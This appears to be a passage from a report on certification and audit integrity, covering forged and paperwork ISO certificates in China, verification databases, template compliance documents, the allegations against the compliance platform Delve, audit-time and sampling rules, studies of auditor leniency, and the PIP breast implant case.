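A larger survey had much more favourable results. In 2015, UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, published answers from representatives of nearly 7,000 companies. Three quarters of them rated the credibility of ISO 9001 certifiers operating in China as good or very good. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral attribute the contrast to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look respectable, and note that CNAS, China's national accreditation body, promoted the survey. Their explanation is plausible, because a company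 that displays a certificate has little reason to say in a survey backed by the accreditation body that certifiers can't be trusted, and a company with a forged certificate would be unlikely to take part.

The survey's figures on speed are more useful, because respondents had less to gain by reporting a suspiciously short time. About 7% of organisations said they obtained the certificate less than three months after deciding to adopt the standard, and another 34% said it took four to six months. Among those certified in the previous three years, close to 12% reported taking less than three months. A small firm with good habits can move quickly, so a short time doesn't prove that a certificate is undeserved. But UNIDO recommended that certifiers look closely at any client claiming to have built its system in three months or less. The survey supports the interviewees' claim that certification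 was getting faster, but it doesn't show how many certificates were fake.

### What Chinese inspectors found

Chinese regulators have since documented several of the practices that the interviewees described. In September 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation published six cases, five about certifiers of management systems or services and one about product certification. 央广网's *斩断虚假认证黑色产业链！市场监管总局公布6起典型案例* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, describes the cases in detail.

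The largest case involved the certifier Beijing Haihang Shidai. Its auditors skipped required site visits, and it forged audit files and issued false results. It also cut audit time, worked outside its approved fields and left certificates in force when clients no longer met the requirements. The regulator confiscated 4,180,900 yuan of illegal income, fined the firm 311,000 yuan and revoked its approval.

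In Shenzhen, a lead auditor left a surveillance audit before the team had examined key premises. The certifier forged meeting records to hide this and reported false audit data to the regulator's online platform. During the investigation, the certifier altered past data in the system to invent a supplementary audit, changed its legal representative and forged resignation papers. The case began with an inspection in 2024 and ended with the certifier losing its approval.

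The smaller cases involve less forgery and more corner-cutting. A certifier investigated in Shanxi shortened an audit on the grounds that its team was experienced and efficient, which the rules don't accept as a reason. One in Henan sent teams without the necessary expertise to ten companies and issued 28 certificates. After further audits, 19 of these remained valid. In Jiangxi, inspectors visiting a certified company found that its certifier had closed a nonconformity after receiving only a letter promising to correct it. The certifier had also treated missing environmental impact documents as a suggestion for improvement, although the law required them.

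The financial penalties deter some certifiers much more than others. The certifier in the Jiangxi case had to give up the 2,100 yuan it had earned and pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. Even if all its income was profit, a 3% chance of getting caught would make such an audit unprofitable on average. The Beijing firm's fine was only about 7% of its illegal income. On the same assumption, the financial penalty would have deterred it only if it expected a chance of getting caught above 90%. Losing its approval, and with it all future certification income, was the more serious punishment.

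These cases were part of a wider campaign in which local regulators dealt with 131 cases against certification bodies from January to August 2026. They imposed 17.36 million yuan in fines and confiscations, or about 130,000 yuan per case, according to *强制性产品认证守底线专项行动* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Inspectors also checked 300 certifiers in voluntary fields and all 34 that certify products under China's compulsory scheme. A rate of misconduct can't be calculated from these totals, because some of the 131 cases came from other inspections and one certifier may account for several. The cases confirm that some approved certifiers skipped visits and invented records a decade after the interviews, but they don't show how many.

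China has published more about such certifiers partly because it licenses and inspects them directly. A country that doesn't inspect certifiers this way will have fewer official cases, regardless of how its auditors behave. Several people in the interview study had seen similar fraud in Europe and North America, and one said that reputable certifiers took part in it in Europe.

### What a database lookup catches

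When Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral did their interviews, a buyer who doubted a certificate had to write to or phone the certifier, which could take weeks. Six interviewees complained that there was no central database. Buyers now have one, IAF CertSearch, which ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* recommends. A search shows whether a certificate is valid and gives its standard, scope, covered sites, certifier and accreditation body.

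In its first years, the database was too incomplete to be much use. Uploading was voluntary, and in early 2021 Ramaley put its contents at 450,000 of about 1.35 million certificates. Many certifiers feared that competitors would use it to poach their clients. A later IAF rule, IAF (2023), made uploading mandatory from 26 October 2024. Johnston (2025), writing for the company that runs the database, reported in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* that certifiers added more than 1.4 million certificates during the year-long transition. According to *IAF CertSearch API* (Johnston, 2025), the database held over 3.2 million certificates from more than 2,400 certifiers by September 2025. This total includes certificates that are no longer valid.

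The rule depends on national accreditation bodies to enforce it. UKAS told its certifiers to comply by the deadline. DAkkS doesn't enforce the rule in Germany. It wants anyone asking about a certificate to show a legitimate interest, and knowing the certificate's number can be enough. If the bank can't find a German supplier in CertSearch, it should ask the certifier before suspecting a forgery.

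Britain also has a database, CertCheck, which UKAS launched in June 2022. UKAS makes uploading certificates a condition of accreditation, and it reported that CertCheck held over 425,000 certificates from more than 285,000 organisations three months after the launch. UKAS (2022) says that users who can't find an organisation there can be confident that it holds no UKAS-accredited certificate. That is nearly right, but UKAS (2023) allows certifiers to limit the information on a client in exceptional circumstances. An organisation that isn't listed may still hold a certificate accredited by another country's body.

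Both databases work well against counterfeits if the buyer compares the details. A search for an invented number finds nothing, and a search for a stolen one brings up another company's name. If Oxbow edited its genuine certificate to add the expenses app, the number and name would match, and only the scope would differ from the database entry. Unaccredited certificates and those backed by an accreditation mill don't appear in either database. If a certificate is missing, it probably isn't accredited, but the bank can't tell from that whether the certifier did any auditing.

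In April 2023, *IAF CertSearch Team Identifies 20,000 Fake or Fraudulent ISO QMS Certs* (Ramaley, 2023) reported far more fakes than the 165 or so known two years earlier. The database's developer, Nigel Johnston, later explained that the team had reached this number through its own research and enquiries from users who couldn't find certificates. The count included organisations that still advertised a certificate after it had lapsed. Such a claim is false, but the company may once have passed a real audit and not updated its website. The number of certificates checked is also unknown, so the 20,000 cases can't be used to calculate a rate of forgery.

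ANAB's notices help buyers recognise particular forgeries and impostors. But ANAB investigates reported misuse and has published only a few dozen notices in over a decade, so a buyer can't treat a company's absence from the list as a sign that its certificate is genuine.

The databases and notices don't expose paperwork certificates or unused systems. The certifier is accredited and the certificate is valid, so a search confirms both. The certifier whose work is in doubt also supplies the database entry, and the Shenzhen case shows that a certifier willing to invent an audit will also enter it in an official system. IAF CertSearch also doesn't let users list all the certificates one certifier has issued, so an outsider couldn't use it to spot an office issuing 700 in a few weeks. An accreditation body, however, could look for such patterns in its certifiers' records.

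The databases become useful again once someone else discovers the problem and a regulator or certifier withdraws the certificate, because buyers who have put the supplier on a watch list then get an alert. Until then, buyers have to check the supplier directly. Some of the managers interviewed in China already did this, auditing every supplier with the same intensity whether it was certified or not, and so paying for work that certification is supposed to spare them.

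## Template systems and ready-made evidence

Suppliers sell ready-made sets of the documents that Oxbow needs for ISO/IEC 27001. Buying a set is legal and often sensible, since small software firms share many risks and the standard requires much the same paperwork from all of them. But Oxbow can end up with a management system that nobody uses if it signs documents describing work that its staff don't do.

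### From a bought manual to a certificate

Suppose a company called Oxbow gets a set of template policies from a compliance platform, though a consultant could email it the same files. Oxbow fills in its name wherever the manual has a blank and has thirty policies by lunchtime. According to one of them, a central program controls every laptop and can erase a stolen one remotely. Oxbow has no such program, and its employees set up their own laptops.

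The risk register, which lists what could go wrong, comes next. The supplier has already entered and scored ten risks, such as phishing and power cuts. All ten apply to Oxbow, but the list leaves out the one any payroll clerk would mention, which is a fraudster changing an employee's bank details the day before payday.

The Statement of Applicability should be based on the company's risks, but the one in this template set comes already filled in, with all 93 controls marked as applied. One of these covers outsourced software development, so Oxbow's statement now says that it supervises contractors, although it has none.

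The set also includes a ready-made internal audit report, minutes of the directors' review and the results of a security incident rehearsal. These records lack only names and dates, which the office manager adds on a Friday afternoon.

The auditor who reads this file will find that the documents are consistent. The policy requires a yearly rehearsal, there is a record of one, and the minutes mention the result. Such consistency normally suggests that a firm follows its own rules, but here it only means that one supplier carefully wrote all the documents. Oxbow could pass stage 1 without anybody having changed how they work.

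### What a firm can honestly copy

Oxbow can honestly adopt somebody else's wording for a policy, as long as it does what the policy promises. A blank form or a suggested agenda does no harm either, but a completed record describes what has already happened, so the minutes of a meeting can only be written after it takes place. The risk register and the Statement of Applicability fall somewhere between policies and records. A supplier's list of common risks is a useful prompt, and a small firm may be right to keep most of it, but the scores and the reasons have to come from someone who has looked at that firm.

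Shared wording is poor evidence of deceit, because two firms with the same password policy may both enforce it, while a third may ignore a policy it wrote itself. A better test is to pick one promise from the manual and ask who carries it out, when they last did so and what evidence it left.

Some gaps between policy and practice are innocent. Oxbow might adopt the laptop policy in January, intending to install the software in March, and then run out of money. If it explains this to the auditor, it has only an unfinished plan. Telling the auditor that the software is running would be a false statement, even if Oxbow were repeating the supplier's wording.

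### How decoupling develops

Researchers call it decoupling when a documented system has little connection with an organisation's daily work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep them separate from the work so that neither disturbs the other.

Olivier Boiral, who later co-wrote the study of fake certificates in China, applied this idea to certified companies. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) examined nine Canadian sites certified to the environmental standard. Much of what the sites did for the standard was ceremonial. It served to show outsiders that they conformed, and was only loosely connected to how people there dealt with environmental problems.

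*ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (Boiral, 2012) draws on 60 interviews in organisations certified to the ISO 9000 family of quality standards, and compares certification with buying a degree. Some students want the diploma for the job market and have little interest in the course, so they cram before the exam. Certified organisations similarly caught up on neglected procedures and records shortly before the auditor's visit.

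Comparing a decoupled company to a student who crams is useful because both can pass a real assessment without forgery or bribery. The comparison is limited, though, because students, unlike companies, can't usually choose and pay their examiner.

Decoupling can build up without anyone planning it. A customer wants a certificate by a certain date, so one manager or consultant writes the system alone because involving everybody would take longer. The staff carry on as before. The manager brings the records up to date before each audit and the auditor passes the firm, which removes the last reason to make the work match the documents. None of this requires lying until someone records an event that never took place. Templates speed up the process because a manager can buy procedures without asking colleagues what they do, which writing them from scratch would require.

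Sixty interviews and nine sites can show how this happens, but they can't establish how common it is or how much it harms a firm's performance.

### Platforms and SOC 2 reports

The best-documented dispute about ready-made evidence mainly concerns SOC 2 reports, which are not ISO certificates, though buyers use them in the same way. For a SOC 2 report, a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) examines a company's security controls under US accounting rules and gives an opinion on them. State boards license these firms and other accountants check their work through peer review, so bodies such as UKAS and ANAB are not involved. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

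A SOC 2 report is much longer than an ISO certificate. It contains the client's description of its own system, followed by each control with the auditor's test and result. Readers can therefore compare SOC 2 reports with one another, which they can't usefully do with ISO certificates.

Accountants were already worried about this market. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of software vendors, some of which promised results in weeks or even hours. Most of the vendors aren't CPA firms and can't sign reports, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones and sometimes with overseas operations. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, a large firm that does these examinations, said that any five reports from a shop of this kind were "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with those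 shops, so O'Brien has an interest in criticizing them. The accountants also praised the software, which can collect evidence directly from a client's systems and replace dozens of screenshots.

### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve, one of these platforms, in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. It soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. In March 2026 a former customer, working with users from other client companies, published an accusation, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), under a pseudonym. It alleged that the company gave its customers false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and passed the reports to firms that signed them without checking.

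The accusation rests partly on a leak. In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms, 575 files in total.

One sentence, about a security program that scans devices automatically, appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. Another, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. Nearly all the reports therefore came from a common template, though they were not necessarily identical throughout. Each client still had to add a short description of itself, a network diagram, an organisation chart and a signature. The sample sentences come from the part in which the client describes its own system, and a platform may reasonably supply draft wording for that part.

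The allegation about the auditor's part of the report is more serious. Some clients' drafts already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's final opinion before the clients had filled in their details. Someone had typed strings of random letters into the spreadsheet, apparently to test it, and the same letters appeared in finished drafts. One client had two drafts, one with Accorp on the cover and the other with Accorian, but both carried Accorp's licence number. An auditor's opinion written before the client has described its system can't be based on an examination of that system.

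According to DeepDelver's account of the customer's experience, Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (hired specialists trying to break into a system) included. The customer accepted the platform's default policies, ten default risks and ready-made board minutes. The work took about four hours, plus two hours per employee. Doing it properly later took more than 200 hours. The auditor's section of the standard report included successful tests of daily backups and regular board meetings, but the customer says it had neither.

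The customer admits that it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, submitted minutes of a board meeting that never took place, and kept quiet when buyers received false answers. Because these admissions are embarrassing, they make the account of how customers used the templates more believable. The claims about what Delve's managers knew and intended are much harder to check.

Delve's default text for board minutes consisted of headings such as budget approval and risk assessment results, with blanks for action items and the date of the next meeting. A board could have used it as an agenda, but it became a false record once a company entered a date and attendees for a meeting nobody held.

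Template text can mislead buyers even when the auditor is careful. Lovable, a software company and Delve customer, got its report from another audit firm, Prescient Assurance, and DeepDelver accepts that Prescient's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable. But the report's company description still contained Delve's standard text, including claims about secure remote access that Prescient had not tested. A buyer who read only the description could have assumed those claims had been audited.

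### The ISO 27001 work

There is less evidence about ISO certification. DeepDelver alleges that Delve sent most of this work to a certifier called Gradient Certification, and that Gradient and Accorp are part of the same operation. The 81 ISO forms were among the files of a spreadsheet named after Accorp's audits. A director of Gradient offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification for less than $2,000. The SOC 2 part would go through Accorp, and one colleague would manage both. Delve's platform listed that colleague as the auditor for both.

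These details suggest that the two firms worked closely together, but they don't prove common ownership. Much of the remaining case against Gradient rests on its addresses, which appear to include a mail drop in the United States and offices in India. A certifier in India can audit as well as one in the United States, so the location matters mainly if somebody sold the service as American. The leaked forms are registrations, not audit reports, so they don't show what Gradient's auditors tested.

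DeepDelver also says that Delve's platform had no real register of information assets. The post describes this register as mandatory for every certified organisation, which is slightly too strong, because an organisation may leave out a control from the standard's annex if it gives a reason. However, it is hard to think of a good reason for a software company not to keep a record of the information it holds.

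### Delve's reply

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company issues compliance reports or produces fake evidence. It said that customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network, and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and alone issue the final reports. According to the response, overlapping text was normal because many clients adopt the same set of controls, and the report templates came from the auditors. It described the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points that customers had to review and change.

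The reply is partly persuasive, because standard controls do produce standard wording, and a customer who submits invented minutes shares the blame for them. But it doesn't explain why drafts would contain test results. By Delve's own account, the customer receives a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. Both sides therefore agree that a draft existed before the testing, but disagree about whether any testing followed.

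In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. The company was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering all active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halting any automation that touched audit work. It also promised direct contact between customers and auditors, and clearer notices that templates were only starting points. These are sensible remedies for the alleged problems, but a company might offer them to calm its customers even if the accusation were false.

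Kaushik also called the affair a targeted cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences to copy its data. DeepDelver reproduces an earlier email, sent to customers after the December leak, in which Kaushik blamed human error for making the document public and confirmed that it contained links to draft audit reports. Both explanations could be true, since an attacker can copy a file that somebody left open. But whether the reports are genuine doesn't depend on why someone copied them.

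### The auditors' replies and the position in December 2026

The auditors have said little in public. Accorp denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a consultancy. *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), a statement from Delve's customer Scape, names Accorp as Scape's auditor. Accorp may have meant only that neither company owns the other, which would be consistent with auditing Delve's customers. Gradient doesn't appear to have replied.

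Scape maintained that its controls were real and operated independently of Delve, and it ordered a second review. Its claim may well be true, since a faulty audit doesn't prove that a customer's security is bad. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x were moving to rival platforms. The Tech reported that by 9 April Delve had disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. These companies had reputations to protect, so their decisions can't be treated as findings against Delve.

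The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is the professional body behind SOC 2. In a notice that was on its ethics page in June, AICPA said it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name, and would act against members who had not followed professional standards, had no licence or had not enrolled in peer review. Its disciplinary power covers accountants, so even an adverse finding would not directly establish whether Delve did anything wrong or whether Gradient's ISO audits were sound.

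As of early December 2026, the allegations appear not to have led to any charge, court ruling or disciplinary finding, and they remain unproven. Delve has confirmed that the drafts leaked and that it supplied ready-made minutes and policies. It is still unclear whether auditors signed without testing and whether Delve's managers knew.

Buyers can't wait to find out whether the allegations against Delve are true. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that if the certifications are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. A bank that accepted one of these reports would do best to ask the supplier for direct evidence of the few controls that matter most to the bank, such as proof that the supplier has restored a recent backup.

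### Testing the claim that nothing happened

In all 259 Type II reports in the leak, the auditor's section included a statement that the control for security incidents could not be tested because there had been no incidents. This sounds damning, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each firm had a 99% chance of getting through its monitoring period, usually three months, without an incident. The chance that all 259 firms did so is then

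0.99^259 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. At 99.5% per firm it would be 27%. DeepDelver doesn't rule out that the firms were simply lucky.

The same 259 reports also contained statements that no customer had left and that key staff had not changed significantly. These are much harder to believe. Suppose only 5% of firms lose a customer in three months, a low estimate for young companies. About 13 of the 259 should then have reported a loss, and the chance that none did is 0.95^259, or roughly one in 590,000. The chance that none lost a customer or had a significant change in key staff would be even lower.

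The 5% is a guess, and the calculation treats the firms as independent. The leak also contained test entries and at least one duplicate, so there were fewer than 259 separate firms. With 200 firms, the chance would still be only about one in 28,500. The argument would fail if most of the firms had no customers to lose, because the chance rises to about 8% if only 50 did. But companies usually buy a SOC 2 report because they sell to other businesses, so most of the firms probably had customers to lose.

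Most likely, somebody copied the statements, and they were false for at least a few firms. The sentence about incidents is missing the same word in every report, which by itself suggests copying. Auditors may still have corrected the drafts later. DeepDelver says they did not, and compares drafts with final reports for two companies, Ziina and Cluely, where the only change was the auditor's signature. An investigator could settle the question by comparing all the final reports with the auditors' working papers.

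### How reviewers now look for copied reports

The AICPA has told peer reviewers to make much the same comparison. In a May 2026 alert, it warned that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or reviewers see other signs of risk, they may pick several reports, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or test procedures suggest that the firm did not plan its work around the client. If reviewers conclude that the work broke professional standards, the firm may have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review completed reports.

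This should work well against a fixed template. A reviewer with five reports from the Delve leak would have seen the repeated results within about an hour.

### When a language model writes the documents

The comparison worked on Delve's reports because the text hardly varied between them. DeepDelver complained that a product sold as AI contained almost no AI, and that customers received the same standard forms. If a language model had written each draft from scratch, a search for one shared sentence would have found very little.

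A model can now produce tailored documents and false records with almost no effort. Given Oxbow's website, its staff list and a few paragraphs about its software, it can write a risk register that includes fraudulent changes to bank details. It can exclude outsourced development from the Statement of Applicability and give the right reason. It can also produce a year of monthly access reviews with different dates and reviewers, including a forgotten account found in May and closed in June. Inventing all this by hand might have taken a person longer than doing the real reviews, and that effort used to discourage some of the cheating.

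Copied wording is therefore still a warning sign, but its absence is much less reassuring than it was. A manual that fitted the firm used to suggest that somebody had thought about how the firm worked, but now it may only mean that a model had the right information. The check based on lost customers would be just as easy to defeat, since a model can invent a departing customer or a small incident for a believable share of firms. Peer reviewers would do better to follow the AICPA's advice on timelines, because a claim that three accountants examined several hundred companies in a year is suspicious however varied their reports are.

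Automation can also spread a false statement further. Delve's tool for answering buyers' security questionnaires handled about 70% of the questions, by DeepDelver's account. It drew on the default policies, so buyers received false assurances that the company using it managed its laptops centrally, had undergone a 200-hour penetration test and regularly practised restoring its backups. The company had not typed these answers itself, but it had accepted the policies they came from and sent them to buyers.

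The same technology could help an honest firm, which can now afford policies that fit it. A model with access to Oxbow's systems could detect that Oxbow has no laptop software and either delete the promise or recommend that the directors buy some. Delve's chatbot did something like this. DeepDelver recalls that the chatbot rated the evidence on the platform as insufficient more than half the time, and the company went ahead anyway.

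Records held by outsiders are harder to fake than Oxbow's own files. A model can write a convincing report of a penetration test that never took place, but an auditor who calls the testing company will learn that it never worked for Oxbow.

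## What a certification audit checks and what it misses

Oxbow's auditor could phone the company that supposedly ran the penetration test, but that takes time. The certifier sets the length of the audit before it has seen much of the client, starting from the number of people who work there.

### How many days an audit takes

For quality, environmental, and health and safety certificates, accredited certifiers work from MD 5, IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023). Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has since taken over revising MD 5, according to its *Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions* (2025). ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents* still lists MD 5 among the rules for certifiers.

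Suppose Oxbow wanted an ISO 9001 certificate covering all 60 of its staff. The table in MD 5 puts firms of 46 to 65 people at 5 days for the initial audit, stages 1 and 2 together. The certifier may then add or subtract time, but it can't cut more than 30% from the table's figure. Each yearly surveillance audit should take about a third as long as the initial audit, and recertification about two thirds as long as a new initial audit would. Certifiers round the results to the nearest half day, which gives Oxbow these figures:

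| Audit | Days from the table | Days after the largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Initial audit | 5 | 3.5 |
| Surveillance, each year | 1.5 | 1 |
| Recertification | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A day here means one auditor working about eight hours, and trainees' time doesn't count. The total includes planning and report writing, but at least 80% of it should normally be spent on the audit itself, between the opening and closing meetings. For Oxbow's initial audit, that means at least 4 days, or 2.8 after the largest cut.

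In the environmental table, the starting number of days also depends on what the client does. It is 8 for a tannery with 60 workers and 3.5 for an office-based firm of the same size.

Certifiers can justify a shorter audit if, for instance, the client's system is mature, its work is low-risk or highly automated, or the certifier already knows the system from certifying it to another standard. Several languages, complicated sites or heavy regulation call for more time. Certifiers can also adjust the headcount. Thirty people who work four hours a day count as fifteen, and a certifier may count fewer people where many do the same repetitive job, as in a call centre. Most of these adjustments are sensible, since an auditor learns little from interviewing dozens of people who do the same job. But they all depend on the certifier's judgement, and the certifier saves money when the audit is shorter.

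The certifier has to record its reasons, give them to the client and make them available to the accreditation body. An accreditation body may also ask a certifier to show that its average audit time isn't far from the table, which would expose a certifier that gave every client the full 30% reduction.

ISO/IEC 27001 has its own rules on audit time, in an annex to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024. The 2015 edition of those rules gave a starting figure of 10 days for a firm of 46 to 65 people, twice the ISO 9001 figure. Ten days divided among the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001's annex is under an hour for each, even if the auditor spends no time on meetings, the risk assessment or the report.

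The current rules let certifiers count people who do identical work differently from other staff, and IAF (2024) lists new requirements for the audit time needed when a client extends its scope. According to the rule quoted in European Accreditation's FAQ, the audit time calculation generally counts everyone working under the organisation's control, wherever they are, so a client can't shorten the audit by spreading its staff across locations.

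A change to remote auditing may matter more. The old rules limited the remote part of an information security audit to 30% of the on-site time, and the new edition lifted that limit, according to TÜV NORD, a German certifier. A firm whose staff all work from home may have no office worth visiting. When a firm does have one, an auditor on a video call sees only what the client shows on camera or shares on screen.

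### What a sample can find

Oxbow's staff are supposed to phone an employee before changing the bank account that receives their pay, and to record the call. Suppose the files hold 5,000 of these records and 5% are false, because a clerk in a hurry ticked the box without calling. The auditor can't check all 5,000. If the auditor picks n records at random and a share f is false, the chance of picking at least one false record is

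1 − (1 − f)^n

If a control failed in 5% of its records, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one failure, and one who checks twenty has a 64% chance. The auditor would need to check 59 records to reach 95% for this one control.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false record they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of twenty falls to 40%. To do better, the auditor would have to compare the records with another source, such as the phone bill.

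Random selection matters even more than sample size. If the auditor asks a manager to bring ten examples, the manager can bring ten good ones, and the auditor has no chance of finding a false record. The manager needn't be dishonest, since most people asked for examples of their work pick tidy ones. The list the auditor chooses from can cause the same problem. An auditor who wants to know whether Oxbow closes leavers' accounts should start from the payroll, which shows everyone who left, because the IT department's list of closed accounts will omit any account that IT forgot to close.

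Small samples are much better at finding widespread failure. If half the calls never took place and the auditor can recognise a false record, ten random records would all look genuine only about once in a thousand audits. An auditor who does everything properly may well miss the problem when 5% of the records are false, but one who misses it when half are false probably didn't choose the records at random or couldn't tell which were false.

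### Notice, scope and grading

Certifiers normally agree the dates of an audit with the client, because the people the auditor needs to interview have to be there and a wasted journey costs money. But notice also gives the client time to tidy up. Oxbow can close the forgotten accounts the week before, and the auditor will then see a control that works on the day of the visit.

Restaurant inspections in southern Nevada suggest that even a very short warning changes what inspectors find. Inspectors there often visit several restaurants in the same building, such as a casino, one after another. The first has no warning, while the others may hear that the inspector has arrived. Between 2014 and 2020, restaurants received about 21% more demerits and about 31% more critical violations when they were inspected first than when the same restaurants were inspected later in a visit. An hour is enough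 time to throw out old food, but certification clients usually get weeks, which is enough time to write a year of minutes.

The scope affects both what the certificate covers and what the auditor can find. The auditor's sample cannot include a false record from Oxbow's expenses app, because the app is outside the scope. A narrower scope also shortens the audit, because only the people inside it count toward audit time. If Oxbow sought ISO 9001 certification for a department of 25, the table would give 3 days instead of 5. The auditor should still ask how the excluded part connects to the rest. If the eight people who run the app can log in to the payroll database, their access is a risk to the certified system.

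After finding a problem, the auditor still has to grade it. Suppose one of ten sampled call records is false. The auditor may call it an isolated lapse and grade it minor. But the 95% confidence interval for the true share of false records runs from under 1% to about 45%, so the sample can't show that the lapse was isolated. A careful auditor would draw more records before deciding, while a lenient or rushed one would grade the problem minor without checking further.

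### How the auditor affects the result

Nobody seems to have published a large study of how ISO auditors differ from one another, but there is a good one on audits of supplier factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, carried out between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest social auditing companies. The auditors checked whether factories followed brands' codes of conduct for suppliers, on matters such as child labour, pay, working hours and safety. About 70% of the audits took place in China, and garments were the largest identified industry.

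The researchers compared each factory with itself at other audits, so differences between good and bad factories don't explain the results. An average audit reported 6.5 violations. From that starting point:

- When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand, auditors reported 8% fewer violations.
- When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer.
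- Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member went with 0.14 more violations, so seven more courses went with about one more violation.
- All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more.

More experienced teams also reported more, although each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

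These effects are modest, and the 8% is small compared with the false readings in Gujarat. One reason may be that the suppliers in this study had little power over the auditor. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that disliked a strict audit usually couldn't switch to another auditor, as Oxbow can. The 8% may therefore understate what happens when the client both chooses and pays the auditor. All the data also come from a single auditing company, so the study can't show how much a more lenient competitor would have missed.

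Short and colleagues counted the violations auditors recorded but had no separate measure of factory conditions. So a team that reports more violations may be finding real ones that others miss, or citing trivial ones. The training result is easier to interpret as better detection, because the courses taught skills such as spotting manipulated payrolls.

About a fifth of the audits in the study were unannounced, and these found only 0.2 more violations on average than announced ones, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers left out each factory's first audit in the data, the gap grew to about 8% and was statistically significant. Perhaps factories learn from the first audit what to hide, but the study wasn't designed to test that. An unannounced visit doesn't help much if the auditor checks the same files in the same way as on an announced one.

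Familiarity seems to affect inspections even when no money is involved. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) examined Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than a returning inspector did on a second visit. The restaurants neither chose nor paid these government inspectors, so the likelier explanations are habit, sympathy or looking in the same places as last time. MD 5 allows certifiers to shorten an audit when they already know the client's system. They need less time to learn the system, but their familiarity is also a reason to look harder.

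An inspector's schedule can also affect how many violations are cited. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already spent inspecting that day, and fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They cited more just after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* shows that more than half of the 12,017 inspections in the sample were not the inspector's first of the day.

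The researchers estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effects of the working day disappeared and the effect of the previous visit doubled. Those conditions are optimistic, since no manager can schedule every inspection right after a visit to a dirty kitchen. The finding about the end of the day applies more readily to certification. An auditor who reaches the last item on the plan at four o'clock on the last afternoon has a strong incentive to accept the first explanation, and a client who helps draw up the timetable can arrange for an awkward item to come last.

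*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a Harvard Business School review by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, brings such findings together but has no sample of its own. It reports that monitors are more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, can sell it other services, are paid by it directly, face more competitors, or have less training. A certifier can change how it trains and rotates its auditors without waiting for a reform of how clients pay. Several managers of auditing companies told Short and colleagues that they assigned auditors mainly by language, availability, minimum training and sometimes industry experience, and few of them worried about sending the same auditor back to a client.

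### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. EU law required PIP to use a notified body, a private body that a member state designates to assess products or manufacturers' quality systems. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German company unrelated to TÜV NORD.

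According to a later EU court judgment, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the industrial silicone and the papers about it before the auditors came. Increasing the sample size in the sampling formula would not have helped, because PIP had already removed the incriminating records.

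French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after doctors reported an unusually high number of ruptures. In 2013 a court in Marseille convicted Mas of fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison. PIP was insolvent by then, so many women sued TÜV instead.

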